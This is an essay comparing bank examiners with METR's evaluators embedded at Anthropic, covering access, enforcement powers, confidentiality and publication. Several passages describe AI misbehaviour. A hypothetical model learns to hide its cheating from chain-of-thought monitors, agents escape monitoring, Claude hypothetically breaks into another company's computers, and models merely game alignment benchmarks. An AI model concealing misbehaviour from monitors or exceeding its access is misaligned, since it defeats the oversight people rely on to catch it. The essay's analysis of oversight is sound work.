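Bank examiners pose the same risk of leaks that Anthropic mentions, since the OCC periodically moves them between banks. Congress dealt with this by making an OCC examiner who discloses a bank's trade secrets without authorisation liable to up to a year in prison and certain to lose the job. METR's evaluators face a lawsuit for breach of contract, which is a weaker deterrent, so Anthropic has a better reason than a bank to withhold some secrets.

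The difference is greatest for legal advice. Normally, a company that voluntarily shows a lawyer's memo to an outsider risks losing the privilege, and someone suing the company could then demand to read the memo. Under Section 1828(x), a bank that gives a privileged document to a federal banking agency as part of supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. The provision does not expressly authorize examiners to demand such documents. The agencies have long maintained that they may, and many bank lawyers disagree, but the protection applies even when a bank shares them voluntarily.

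Anthropic has no equivalent protection when it shows a document to a nonprofit like METR. Suppose its lawyers investigate an incident in which Claude broke into another company's computers. Their memo might contain the best account of what went wrong, but Anthropic would have sound legal reasons to withhold it from METR, even if everyone at the company wanted to share it. METR could still interview the engineers and read the logs, because privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. Congress could fix this by extending a rule like section 1828(x) to embedded evaluators.

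A right to see everything doesn't guarantee that examiners will see it. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2013 that JPMorgan had temporarily stopped giving the OCC its investment bank's daily profit-and-loss reports. The bank resumed sending them after examiners objected. The objection worked because the examiners knew the reports existed and the bank knew the examiners were entitled to them.

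### Access under a contract

METR's access depends on an agreement that Anthropic chose to sign. A contract is stronger than a promise in a blog post, because METR could in principle sue Anthropic for breaking it. But a nonprofit would hesitate to sue over a missing document, and by the time a judge ruled, the model might be obsolete. A contract also doesn't oblige a company to sign another one when it ends.

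In September, before Anthropic announced these terms, Gyges objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. The October contract partly addresses this objection because Anthropic has now bound itself. But the concern about what happens later remains, because an evaluator who hopes to still be embedded at Anthropic next year has a reason to choose requests carefully, even if Anthropic threatens no one.

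If Anthropic started refusing important requests, METR's best remedy would be publicity. METR has kept the right to state how much access and information it received, and disclosing the refusals would embarrass a company that has made openness to evaluators part of its case for trust. This remedy works only for refusals that the evaluators notice. It would also work less well against a company that did not mind the embarrassment, though such a company would be unlikely to invite evaluators in the first place.

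One advantage of voluntary access is that Anthropic's staff may speak more candidly to an evaluator they regard as a colleague than a banker does to an examiner who can question people under oath and whose notes may later support a fine. For example, an engineer might mention that a safety test felt rushed, which METR would probably not have learned through a subpoena. But the engineer is also free to say nothing, and may prefer to if worried about a deadline or a bonus.

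A legal right of access would fit badly with some of this informality, but it would protect METR when relations were poor, which is most likely when the evaluators have found something serious. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, and EconoTimes reports that the proposal will cover access, among other subjects.

### Six evaluators and a hundred examiners

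JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had about 110 examiners on its premises in 2012, about 70 from the OCC and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the *New York Times* reported that May. According to its annual report, the bank had about 260,000 employees at the end of 2011, or roughly 2,400 for every examiner. It now has more than 300,000.

Anthropic is far smaller than JPMorgan, and press reports early in 2026 put its workforce in the low thousands. With six evaluators, it would need about 14,000 employees to match JPMorgan's ratio of employees to examiners. If it had 5,000, it would have one evaluator for about every 830 employees, nearly three times as many per employee as JPMorgan had examiners.

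| | Examiners or evaluators | Employees | Employees for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, 2012 | about 110 | about 260,000 | about 2,400 |
| A company of 5,000 with METR's team | 6 | 5,000 | about 830 |
| A company of 14,000 with METR's team | 6 | 14,000 | about 2,300 |

This is a poor measure for comparing the two teams. It makes METR's look well staffed, which is surprising given Gyges's complaint that METR did not have enough staff to check Anthropic. But a large share of JPMorgan's employees serve customers in branches and call centres, and an examiner worried about the bank's survival can ignore most of them. A frontier developer has a higher proportion of people whose decisions could affect a dangerous model.

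The number of employees is also a poor measure of how much work evaluators have to watch. Anthropic estimated in September that AI was leading 26 percent of its research and development, although it counted none of the work as fully autonomous. AI agents are not included in the headcount, but evaluators may have to read their logs. As Anthropic hands more research to agents, METR's six evaluators could have much more to examine even if the number of employees per evaluator stays the same.

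The six may not all be at Anthropic full time, either. For the assessment from August to October, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. Resident examiners work on their bank full time and can call on specialists from their agency when they lack expertise in a subject. The METR team's separation from the rest of the organization makes it harder to get such help.

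The number of important subjects each team can cover properly would be a more useful measure. GovAI recommends that embedded evaluators start with at least three: how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Six people could plausibly keep up with three subjects, but they could not also check every training run, every safety test and the security of the whole company. Their presence in the building is not evidence that they have.

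### Expertise and repeatable tests

Irene Solaiman cautioned that evaluators who can see everything may still not know how to interpret what they see. She added that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. She gave the example of an AI agent, which consists of a model and a harness, the surrounding software that lets it act. A weaker model with a better harness may outperform a stronger one. Two competent evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model because they set it up differently.

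Solaiman also pointed out that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Companies such as Anthropic guard these closely. When METR draws a conclusion from data it can see only at Anthropic, researchers elsewhere cannot check it by rerunning the analysis. Anthropic could partly solve this by admitting a second team to work on the same problem without seeing METR's answer. Its plan to have several evaluators at the third level would make that possible.

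Bank examiners have an easier job in this respect. Banks keep their accounts under common rules, and examiners at different banks use the same rating system, so a competent examiner can recognize a bad loan at an unfamiliar bank. Examiners still disagree about management and other matters of judgment, but they can draw on extensive shared practice and many past bank failures.

No such body of practice exists for assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on those tests. An embedded evaluator has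 a better chance of finding out, since the evidence may lie in how the company trained the model. METR's team will have to develop much of its method as it works, without the kind of manual that bank examiners have.

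## What can each team require the company to do?

The agency that employs a resident examiner can order the bank to change its practices, stop growing, replace its executives or close. No agency with those powers backs METR's evaluators.

### From a remark to a closure

US regulators usually correct banks in steps, starting with mild measures, but in an emergency they can go straight to severe ones.

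| Step | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Informal criticism | Tells managers about a weakness | Resident examiners |
| Supervisory finding | Demands a plan and a correction | Examiner-in-charge, with the supervisory office's support |
| Rating downgrade | Raises the bank's costs and makes expansion harder | The agency |
| Limit on growth | Stops the bank from adding assets or new businesses | Senior agency officials |
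| Binding order | Requires a change that a court can enforce | Senior agency officials |
| Fine | Costs up to about $2.5 million a day for the worst violations | Senior agency officials |
| Removal | Bars a person from working in banking | Senior agency officials |
| Closure | Puts the bank in the hands of the FDIC | The head of the agency, or the state that chartered the bank |

Most of what supervisors tell a bank has no legal force, but Tarullo observes that it usually changes what the bank does. Managers know that the agency can take harsher steps. They also need its approval for many ordinary plans, from opening a branch to merging with a competitor, and ignoring a finding may make that approval harder to get. A poor rating also raises the price of deposit insurance.

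Most of the binding measures are in section 1818 of Title 12 of the US Code. The section began as a power to end a bank's deposit insurance. Few banks could survive that, so the power was of little use against moderate problems. Tarullo recounts that in 1966 Congress let the agencies remove officials for certain kinds of misconduct and order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Congress added fines in 1978.

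If a bank contests an order, the agency sends it a notice of charges and an administrative law judge holds a hearing. The head of the agency then decides, and the bank can appeal to a federal court. Most banks agree to an order instead, since a public fight with a regulator would alarm their depositors and investors. When waiting would be dangerous, for instance because the bank might become insolvent before the case is decided, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to set it aside.

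Besides forbidding something, an agency's order can make a bank repay customers, sell assets, hire qualified managers or stop growing. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to keep its total assets at or below their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank also agreed to replace four directors. Its main competitors remained free to grow until the Fed lifted the cap in June 2025.

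To remove someone from banking, an agency has to prove three things. The person must have broken the law, engaged in an unsafe practice or breached a duty to the bank. The conduct must have harmed the bank or its depositors, threatened to do so, or benefited the person. It must also have involved dishonesty or shown a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Wells Fargo's former chief executive, John Stumpf, accepted a lifetime ban and paid $17.5 million in a 2020 settlement with the OCC.

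Resident examiners can only recommend these measures. Senior officials and the agency's lawyers review each recommendation, and the Federal Reserve Board in Washington imposed the Wells Fargo cap. This review protects banks from one examiner's bad judgment or temper. It also means examiners can be right about a serious problem and still fail to persuade their superiors.

### Narrower grounds for criticism

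Since 2025 regulators have made it harder for examiners to take even the early steps. The Fed, in an April 2026 memo, and the OCC and the FDIC, in standards adopted in August, directed examiners to focus on serious financial harm. The OCC and the FDIC had also set out to define "unsafe or unsound practice", the phrase that much of section 1818 depends on, so the change affects binding orders as well as findings.

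Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound practice." For decades the agencies and many courts used a description that John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave Congress in 1966. It covered imprudent conduct whose possible consequences included an "abnormal risk" of loss. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed counting imprudent conduct only if it had already materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or if continuing it was likely to cause such harm or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

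Suppose a flaw in a bank's payment system has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a costly breakdown next year. An examiner could fairly call that an abnormal risk. Under the proposed definition, the agency could order a repair only if it argued that material harm was likely or that the flaw endangered the insurance fund. The proposal set a slightly lower standard for supervisory findings, which examiners could issue if they could reasonably expect harm under foreseeable conditions. The agencies also said they would generally lower a bank's composite rating below satisfactory only if they had issued such a finding or taken an enforcement action.

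Banks had reason to want a definition of "unsafe or unsound," because the loose phrase let an examiner turn a personal preference into a demand. Findings are confidential, so a bank couldn't easily find out whether its competitors faced the same demand. But the narrower test works better for dangers that build up gradually on a balance sheet than for rare, sudden ones. It would be a poor model for AI, where evaluators worry most about accidents that have not happened yet and may be unlikely in any particular month.

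A bank with weak computer defenses, for example, may look healthy until someone attacks it. On October 23, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the regulators to scrap the policies that had made it harder to criticize banks and to escalate that criticism. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

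She was adding to an argument that Democrats had made before. In a June 3 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they named Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a model that could help attackers find and exploit software weaknesses, and complained that the government had "slashed" the number of bank examiners (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). One of Anthropic's own products was therefore part of the case for stronger bank examination three months before Amodei cited bank examiners as a precedent.

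Regulators can still use every step in the table, but the new policies require examiners to have more evidence of harm before they start. Regulators can reverse those policies without asking Congress.

### What METR can do about a problem

METR can investigate, tell Anthropic what it has found and publish its conclusions, but it cannot stop a training run, delay a release, set a deadline for a repair or punish anyone for missing one.

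In the earlier example, an evaluator discovers that Anthropic's monitoring system has missed one research group's AI agents. The evaluator tells the group's manager, who agrees that this is bad and promises to fix it after a deadline three weeks away. METR might think that the agents should stop work until someone can watch them. It can say so to more senior people and, if they disagree, to the public, but the agents keep running in the meantime.

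JPMorgan had a similar failure in monitoring its traders. In March 2024 the OCC fined the bank $250 million because its system for detecting misconduct had left out billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues. The Federal Reserve fined the parent company about $98 million more. The OCC also ordered JPMorgan to get the OCC's approval before trading on new venues, so that the bank would not widen the gap while repairing it. METR could recommend the same precaution to Anthropic, but Anthropic could decline.

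Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar, considers this difference fundamental. She told CNBC in mid-September, according to a summary by 凤凰网, that besides stopping a line of business, bank regulators can limit a bank's growth, force changes in its management and, in extreme cases, close it. She did not know what evaluators without such powers would be doing at an AI company. If the company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, she thought, they resemble an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

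Hill spoke a month before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, and the comparison with a compliance department is now a little unfair. A compliance officer who published a critical report about the company without permission would probably be fired, whereas METR's evaluators have a contractual right to do so. But her main objection still stands, because the October terms gave METR no power to make Anthropic act.

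Hill told CNBC that if AI leaders really believe their technology could destroy society, they need an independent overseer who can switch it off. Her argument is especially awkward for Anthropic because Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, and a published report would come too late to help if that happened.

Anthropic could not have given METR a bank regulator's powers, since only a legislature can do that. It could have offered something smaller by contract, such as a promise to delay a release for two weeks if METR objected in writing. But METR is a private nonprofit that no voter chose, and a mistaken objection could cost Anthropic a lot of money and help a less careful competitor. These are good reasons to keep such a power short and specific, or to give it to a public body, but weaker reasons to have no such power at all.

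Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, said at a Politico event that week that safety oversight could not run on an honor system or rely on AI companies evaluating themselves, and that Anthropic wanted to work out an arrangement with the government.

### Testing models without a veto

Albert Ziegler's account of working without a veto is more encouraging. He told CNBC that his team's work at XBOW is much less dramatic than people might expect from talk of existential threats. The team might find that a model produces nonsense when a request has an unusual format, or that the safety checks around the model need to intervene more often. The team has not seen the combination of hidden scheming and unprecedented ability that people fear most.

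Ziegler acknowledged that evaluators have no veto. They can find a risk that the developer missed, put it on record and make sure the company makes an informed decision about it before release.

This role is useful. Many dangerous decisions in large organizations happen because the person in charge never hears about the problem, or hears a version that several layers of staff have softened. Once an evaluator has described a risk in writing, an executive who goes ahead anyway can't later claim not to have known. A written report will often be enough to get the faults Ziegler describes fixed, because the developer wants a model that works and has little reason to leave them alone.

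Understanding a problem is less likely to be enough to make a company fix it when the repair is expensive. A company may know that a model needs another two months of work and still release it because a competitor is about to launch. Bank regulators have their powers largely for cases where a bank's interests conflict with the regulator's aims, while Ziegler's experience is mostly of cases where developer and evaluator want the same thing.

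Deborah Raji, who studies audits of algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, judges an audit by whether an unfavorable finding has consequences. She calls an audit that has none "audit washing". Whether METR's arrangement passes her test depends on what other people do with METR's reports.

### Can publicity replace an order?

Customers, investors, lawmakers and Anthropic's own executives may all act on what METR publishes, and a critical report can harm Anthropic's reputation. Bank examiners mostly can't use publicity this way because they must keep their ordinary findings secret, so a confidential letter from the OCC wouldn't harm a bank's reputation.

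Some customers would have to pay attention to METR's findings. Many large companies review the safety of the software they buy, and US bank regulators expect banks to manage the risks of depending on outside suppliers. If METR reported that Anthropic had lost track of some of its agents, a bank that used Claude might have to explain to its own examiners why it was still comfortable doing so.

Investors have a different kind of leverage, through securities law. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November, and US law forbids a public company to mislead them about things that matter to the value of their shares. If a METR report contradicted Anthropic's account of its safeguards, shareholders' lawyers would probably consider whether to sue.

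METR can also inform lawmakers. In September, Chris Painter submitted testimony to the Senate that, according to METR, covered the attack by OpenAI's agents, patterns in the risks from AI agents across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents. Senators can use that material to write a law even if the companies concerned would prefer no law.

Several frontier developers have also published policies that promise stronger precautions at certain thresholds, such as a particular level of ability in biology or AI research. An evaluator's evidence can make it hard for a company to claim that it remains below a threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of AI-accelerated progress, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its threshold for such progress. However, it based the decision on what it expected of future models.

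METR has already got Anthropic to revise part of a risk report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger of AI automating research, and judged that Anthropic had not supported its conclusion well enough. METR published its original review together with an updated one that reflected the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised a further review if the revised public text differed in any way that affected its opinion. Bank examiners follow up their findings in a somewhat similar way, but METR did so in public and had no means of enforcement beyond its opinion. The changes were to Anthropic's argument, and they do not establish that Anthropic changed how it built or guarded its models.

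METR has used a similar method with OpenAI. In October 2025, it published its recommendations on how OpenAI tested the risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, along with OpenAI's response. Publishing both lets readers see which advice a company took. If METR did the same regularly at Anthropic and gave each recommendation a date, the result would be fairly similar to a bank's action plan.

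Publicity is slow, however. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report did not appear until October and November, whereas a regulator's temporary order would have taken effect the day the company received it.

METR's readers also have mixed motives. Customers want safe models, but they also want cheap and capable ones. Most of the damage from a runaway swarm of agents would fall on people who had never bought anything from Anthropic. Investors may even reward a company for releasing a risky model early. Publicity will probably work best on embarrassing problems that are cheap to fix, and a bank regulator hardly needs its strongest powers for those.

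### What counts as a failure?

Before an overseer can require a correction, someone has to decide what counts as poor performance. Tarullo explains that regulators want to limit a bank's risk of failure but can't measure it directly, so they measure substitutes such as its capital and liquidity. AI evaluators face the same difficulty with measurement.

The main capital rule compares a bank's common equity, the money its shareholders have at stake, with its assets, weighted by risk. An insured bank generally needs a ratio of at least 4.5 percent. Suppose a bank has $200 billion in risk-weighted assets and $10 billion in common equity, a ratio of 5 percent. If it loses $1.5 billion, its equity falls to $8.5 billion and the ratio to about 4.25 percent. The law then counts the bank as undercapitalized, requires it to submit a plan to restore its capital, and restricts its growth in the meantime.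 If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its total assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or put it under a conservator.

These consequences follow without anyone having to establish whether the managers are prudent. The ratio can be wrong, because a bank may overvalue its assets, but the examiner and the bank at least agree on which number is in dispute.

Banks must also follow rules that fill half a dozen volumes of the Code of Federal Regulations, and examiners work from detailed manuals. Tarullo argues that the capital and liquidity rules now reflect the government's decision about how much risk to accept in exchange for more lending. The examiner's distinctive job is to notice when a bank is undermining that decision without breaking a rule.

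AI evaluators have nothing comparable to a capital ratio. METR has no numerical threshold above which a model is too dangerous to train further, and no agency has decided how much risk the public should bear in exchange for better AI. METR can usefully check whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, but Anthropic wrote them and can change them. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. An evaluator checking compliance with the current policy would have no grounds to object that Anthropic had broken the old one.

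A company can also follow all its procedures and still build an unsafe model. Christina Ho, a former member of the board that oversees US auditors, told CNBC that traditional audits often focus on whether a company follows the right processes. She said that AI auditors would have to check the systems themselves and what they produce, and that very few people can do that.

Hill's second objection was that giving supervisors free rein does not work unless standards bind them too. Frontier AI has no set of rules establishing which conduct is forbidden, where evaluators may use their discretion and what follows from a serious finding. Banks have some protection on all three points. For example, they can challenge an order in court, and each federal banking agency must let them appeal an examiner's findings and ratings to someone else at the agency.

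Embedded evaluators have no such standards yet, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced its partnership with Accenture. The lack of rules does less harm while METR can only publish its findings, because Anthropic can rebut a bad report. If a law let evaluators stop a release, Anthropic would need some of the protections banks have, starting with clearly stated grounds for stopping one.

### California's and New York's laws

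Two state laws give evaluators a little more support. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In the framework, the company must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it will do then, how it protects the model's weights, and how it deals with risks from using models internally.

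SB 53 makes these commitments legally binding, because a company must follow the framework it publishes. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

METR does not enforce SB 53, but the law could give its reports some legal weight. If METR published evidence that Anthropic had ignored a safeguard in its framework, the attorney general could investigate and sue. This is the closest METR comes to being like a resident examiner whose evidence leads to an enforcement action, but the attorney general doesn't employ METR's evaluators and has no duty to read their reports. Anthropic may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million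 fine would also be small for a company of Anthropic's size.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state put its new AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks.

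The office will assess developers and publish annual reports, but it will not have a bank supervisor's power to stop a dangerous business. The version of the law that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer, because it barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor later negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

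## Who gets to read the findings?

Resident examiners are not allowed to tell the public what they find at a bank, and the bank is not allowed to share it either. METR's evaluators, by contrast, are at Anthropic largely so that they can publish what they find.

### Confidential supervisory information

US regulators treat examination findings and ratings as confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve's definition, in *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, 2020), covers non-public information that the Fed creates or obtains while supervising or investigating a bank, and anything derived from it. This includes examination reports, letters from examiners, and even a paragraph in the bank's own board minutes that reveals what an examiner said.

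The Fed considers this information its own property even when the bank has it. A bank may share it with its directors and employees, and where necessary with its lawyers, its auditors and contractors who agree in writing to protect it. Most other people need permission from the Fed's general counsel and must show a "substantial need" that outweighs confidentiality. Anyone subpoenaed for the information must normally tell the Fed and refuse to hand it over.

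A bank's business records belong to the bank unless they reveal what examiners think. The bank can therefore tell investors that its computer defenses are weak, and securities law may require it to, but it can't tell them that its examiners agree.

Besides the penalties for leaking a bank's trade secrets, the OCC's rule warns of prosecution under a federal law against stealing government property, which carries up to ten years in prison. In 2015 a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs pleaded guilty under that law, as did the New York Fed employee who had passed him confidential documents. The Fed fined Goldman $36.3 million in 2016.

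### The reasons for secrecy

In August, the OCC (2026) explained the case for secrecy in a proposal to relax some of it. It first argued that bad news could drive away a bank's customers and investors and might start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. A bank has lent out most of that money and can't repay everyone at once, so a run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered.

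The second reason is candor. Banks would be wary of sharing information with their examiners if they expected the findings to become public, and the OCC fears that it would find it harder to give meaningful criticism.

Publishing bad news about banks can cause a run, but it doesn't always. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators published estimates of how much each of the 19 largest banking groups would lose in a deeper recession, and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion between them. No run followed, and many economists credit the publication with calming investors. However, the government had also promised to provide capital to banks that could not raise it privately, so investors learned about the losses and the remedy together.

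Anthropic can't suffer a bank run, because its customers may stop using Claude but have no deposits to withdraw. The best reason for keeping a bank's rating secret therefore doesn't apply to METR's conclusions. Anthropic's concerns about attackers and competitors usually justify withholding details such as a training method or a flaw in a safeguard, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding the fact that an evaluator is worried.

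### What the public learns about a bank

Section 1818(u) of Title 12 requires the agencies to publish their final enforcement orders, which is how the public knew about the limit on Wells Fargo's growth. If a bank agrees to an order, the order remains secret until both sides have signed it. An agency may delay publication for a reasonable time if publishing the order would seriously threaten the bank's safety. Regulators also publish some other material about individual banks, including stress-test results for the largest banks and evaluations of how well banks serve poorer neighborhoods.

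Most of bank examiners' findings never lead to an enforcement order, and the public may learn about serious ones too late to act. Silicon Valley Bank's unresolved findings, for example, became public only after the bank failed in 2023.

The OCC wrote in August that its current rules give too much weight to confidentiality and make it harder for the public to hold the agency accountable. Under its proposed rules, banks could share confidential supervisory information without asking first in six situations, such as negotiating a merger or hiring a senior executive. Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026) adds that they could share it with affiliated companies and with American contractors who sign a confidentiality agreement.

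The OCC also proposed removing the warning about criminal penalties, which it believes discourages lawful disclosures, and claiming ownership only of information in its own possession. According to the OCC's bulletin *Bank Supervision* (2026), the proposal also includes the release of some older supervisory information. The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Disclosure of Information* (2026) had announced a similar plan in June to let banks share more information for business purposes.

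These changes would mainly help banks deal with their business partners. A company negotiating to buy a bank might get to read its latest examination report, but the bank's depositors still could not. Releasing old findings would help historians and journalists somewhat, but findings that are years old are of little use to people deciding where to keep their money.

### METR's right to publish

Anthropic's three levels of access come with different rights to publish. Evaluators at the first level need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second level, they can publish without approval, but Anthropic may redact certain categories of information. The evaluators may then say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified.

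METR, at the third level, can see more than a second-level evaluator but has no additional freedom to publish.

Anthropic cannot suppress a whole METR report, but it can remove certain categories of material, such as confidential intellectual property. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) told French readers that the company would be unable to silence its new evaluators, which is true only of reports as a whole. Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of the categories, so even a short list could cover a lot if Anthropic interpreted it broadly. METR's main protections are its rights to object publicly and to state what access and information it actually received.

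METR worked under weaker terms earlier in the year. For its spring report on several AI companies, METR let any participant withdraw silently before approving the use of the company's non-public information. Readers could not tell whether a company had dropped out after an embarrassing discovery. METR flagged a participant's redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this was a subjective judgment and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

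Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's October 20 review, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it removed nothing. For METR's November assessment of AI-accelerated research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR published its own approach to risk assessment on October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement. In line with that approach, METR had the right in its November report to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Readers of that report at least know that something is missing and how much it matters, which is a clear improvement on the spring report, whose readers sometimes could not tell.

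Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but ideally they could check the scientific judgments. Publishing would also let competitors copy safety practices that work, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones, which depositors can hardly do with bank examiners.

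### A finding that rests on redacted evidence

Suppose METR's evaluators study a new method that Anthropic is using to train an unreleased model. In 100 tests where an older model cheated, it mentioned the cheating in its chain of thought in 80. After the new training, the model mentions it in 15 out of 100. Anthropic's monitoring depends on reading chains of thought, so the evaluators conclude that the monitoring would probably miss serious misbehavior.

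Anthropic accepts that the numbers are correct but decides that the training method and the test results are confidential intellectual property. METR disagrees that the results are confidential, but Anthropic makes the final decision. METR publishes its conclusion that the monitoring of one model is inadequate. It adds that this conclusion depends significantly on redacted information and that it considers part of the redaction unjustified.

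The public would learn that people with inside access are worried, roughly what worries them, and that they object to what Anthropic removed. A senator or a large customer could start asking questions based on that, but neither would have heard about a comparable finding at a bank.

But nobody outside would learn that the figure had fallen from 80 to 15, or whether METR had run a hundred tests or five. An outside scientist might suspect a harmless explanation, such as easier tests that required less written reasoning, but would have no data to check it against. Another company about to adopt the same training method would get no specific warning. And if Anthropic replied that METR was reading too much into the results, METR could not quote the results to defend its interpretation.

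Even the conclusion could be hard to state. METR found it difficult to describe some of the November redactions clearly without revealing the sensitive information. In this example, Anthropic might object that linking the weaker monitoring to a new kind of training would reveal that the training exists. METR would then have to word its warning more vaguely, and readers might reasonably assume the problem was minor.

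If the same finding concerned a bank, the examiners would send all the test results to their supervisory office, which could seek an order requiring the bank to stop using the model until the monitoring worked.

| Who is reading | A serious finding at a bank | The same finding at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's managers | The finding and the evidence | The finding and the evidence |
| Government officials | The finding and the evidence | The redacted report |
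| Competitors | Nothing, unless there is an order | The redacted report |
| The public | Nothing, unless there is an order | The redacted report |

METR's evaluators may have a narrow exception to the second row. Federal trade-secret law protects someone who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official in order to report a suspected violation of the law. Weak monitoring could be a violation if Anthropic had promised better monitoring in the safety framework that California requires it to follow. Without such a promise, weak monitoring might be dangerous but legal, and this protection would not help the evaluators.

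An examiner's secrecy is tolerable because the regulator who receives the findings can act on them. Depositors don't need to know that a bank has weak controls if the OCC makes the bank fix them. But depositors are relying on officials to be brave and competent, and they usually can't tell whether the officials are until a bank fails.

If METR kept its findings secret, as bank examiners do, it would have little influence, because Anthropic would be free to ignore them. METR therefore needs publicity much more than an examiner does, and each piece of evidence that Anthropic removes makes METR less persuasive.

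Giving METR's unredacted reports to a government agency would solve much of this problem, even if the agency had no power to give orders. In the example, its staff could see the fall from 80 to 15 and tell Congress whether METR's alarm was reasonable, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

### Does publication make staff less candid?

METR can't fine anyone, but it can publish its findings. An Anthropic engineer who knows this may hesitate to say that a safety test was rushed.

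No study has measured whether employees of AI companies speak less freely to evaluators who publish. Bank regulators, who have long experience of examinations, are confident that secrecy encourages candor, but they also benefit from secrecy because it protects them from criticism. Secrecy also does not guarantee candor. JPMorgan withheld its daily profit-and-loss reports from the OCC for a time, even though the OCC would have kept them confidential.

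Some evidence comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. In 1993 its members discovered that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared how members spoke before and after. They found that less experienced members came better prepared but also became more conformist. By their measure of influence, the better preparation mattered more than the conformity.

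The parallel is loose because the Fed published each person's remarks under their name, while METR publishes conclusions and can leave names out. An engineer whose remark appears unattributed in a long report has less to worry about than a central banker whose words historians will read. But Anthropic has only six evaluators in its offices, so a manager might easily guess who had talked to them about a particular test.

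Anthropic's redaction right may make its staff more candid. Employees might avoid discussing a secret training method with METR unless they knew the company could keep it out of the report. The evaluators would then be better informed, even if they couldn't publish everything they learned.

Lawsuits may discourage candor more than publication does. If shareholders sued Anthropic over its safety claims, their lawyers could ask a court to make METR hand over its interview notes, including remarks left out of its reports. A bank employee has more protection, because the Fed tells anyone with confidential supervisory information to resist such a demand and can go to court to oppose it. METR could ask a judge to limit who sees its notes, but it has no government agency to assert that the notes are privileged.

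## How independent is each team of the company it examines?

A bank can't choose its examiners, dismiss them or refuse to pay for them. Anthropic chose METR and may decline to renew its contract, but it pays METR no money. Bank examiners are therefore better protected from removal, but METR is less financially dependent on the company it examines.

### Who appoints and pays bank examiners

The OCC and the FDIC employ their examiners as federal civil servants and decide which banks they examine. A bank can complain about its examiner-in-charge, but only the agency can reassign or discipline that person. Complaints may still have some effect, as the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of sidelined Federal Reserve examiners suggests.

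The New York Fed's examiners are a more complicated case. They work for a regional Reserve Bank whose shares belong to its member commercial banks. Those banks elect six of its nine directors, including three who represent the banks. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, was a director from 2007 to 2012, while the New York Fed was supervising his company. The arrangement looks odd even though the directors take no part in supervising individual banks and Congress, in 2010, took away the vote that the three bank representatives had on who becomes the Reserve Bank's president.

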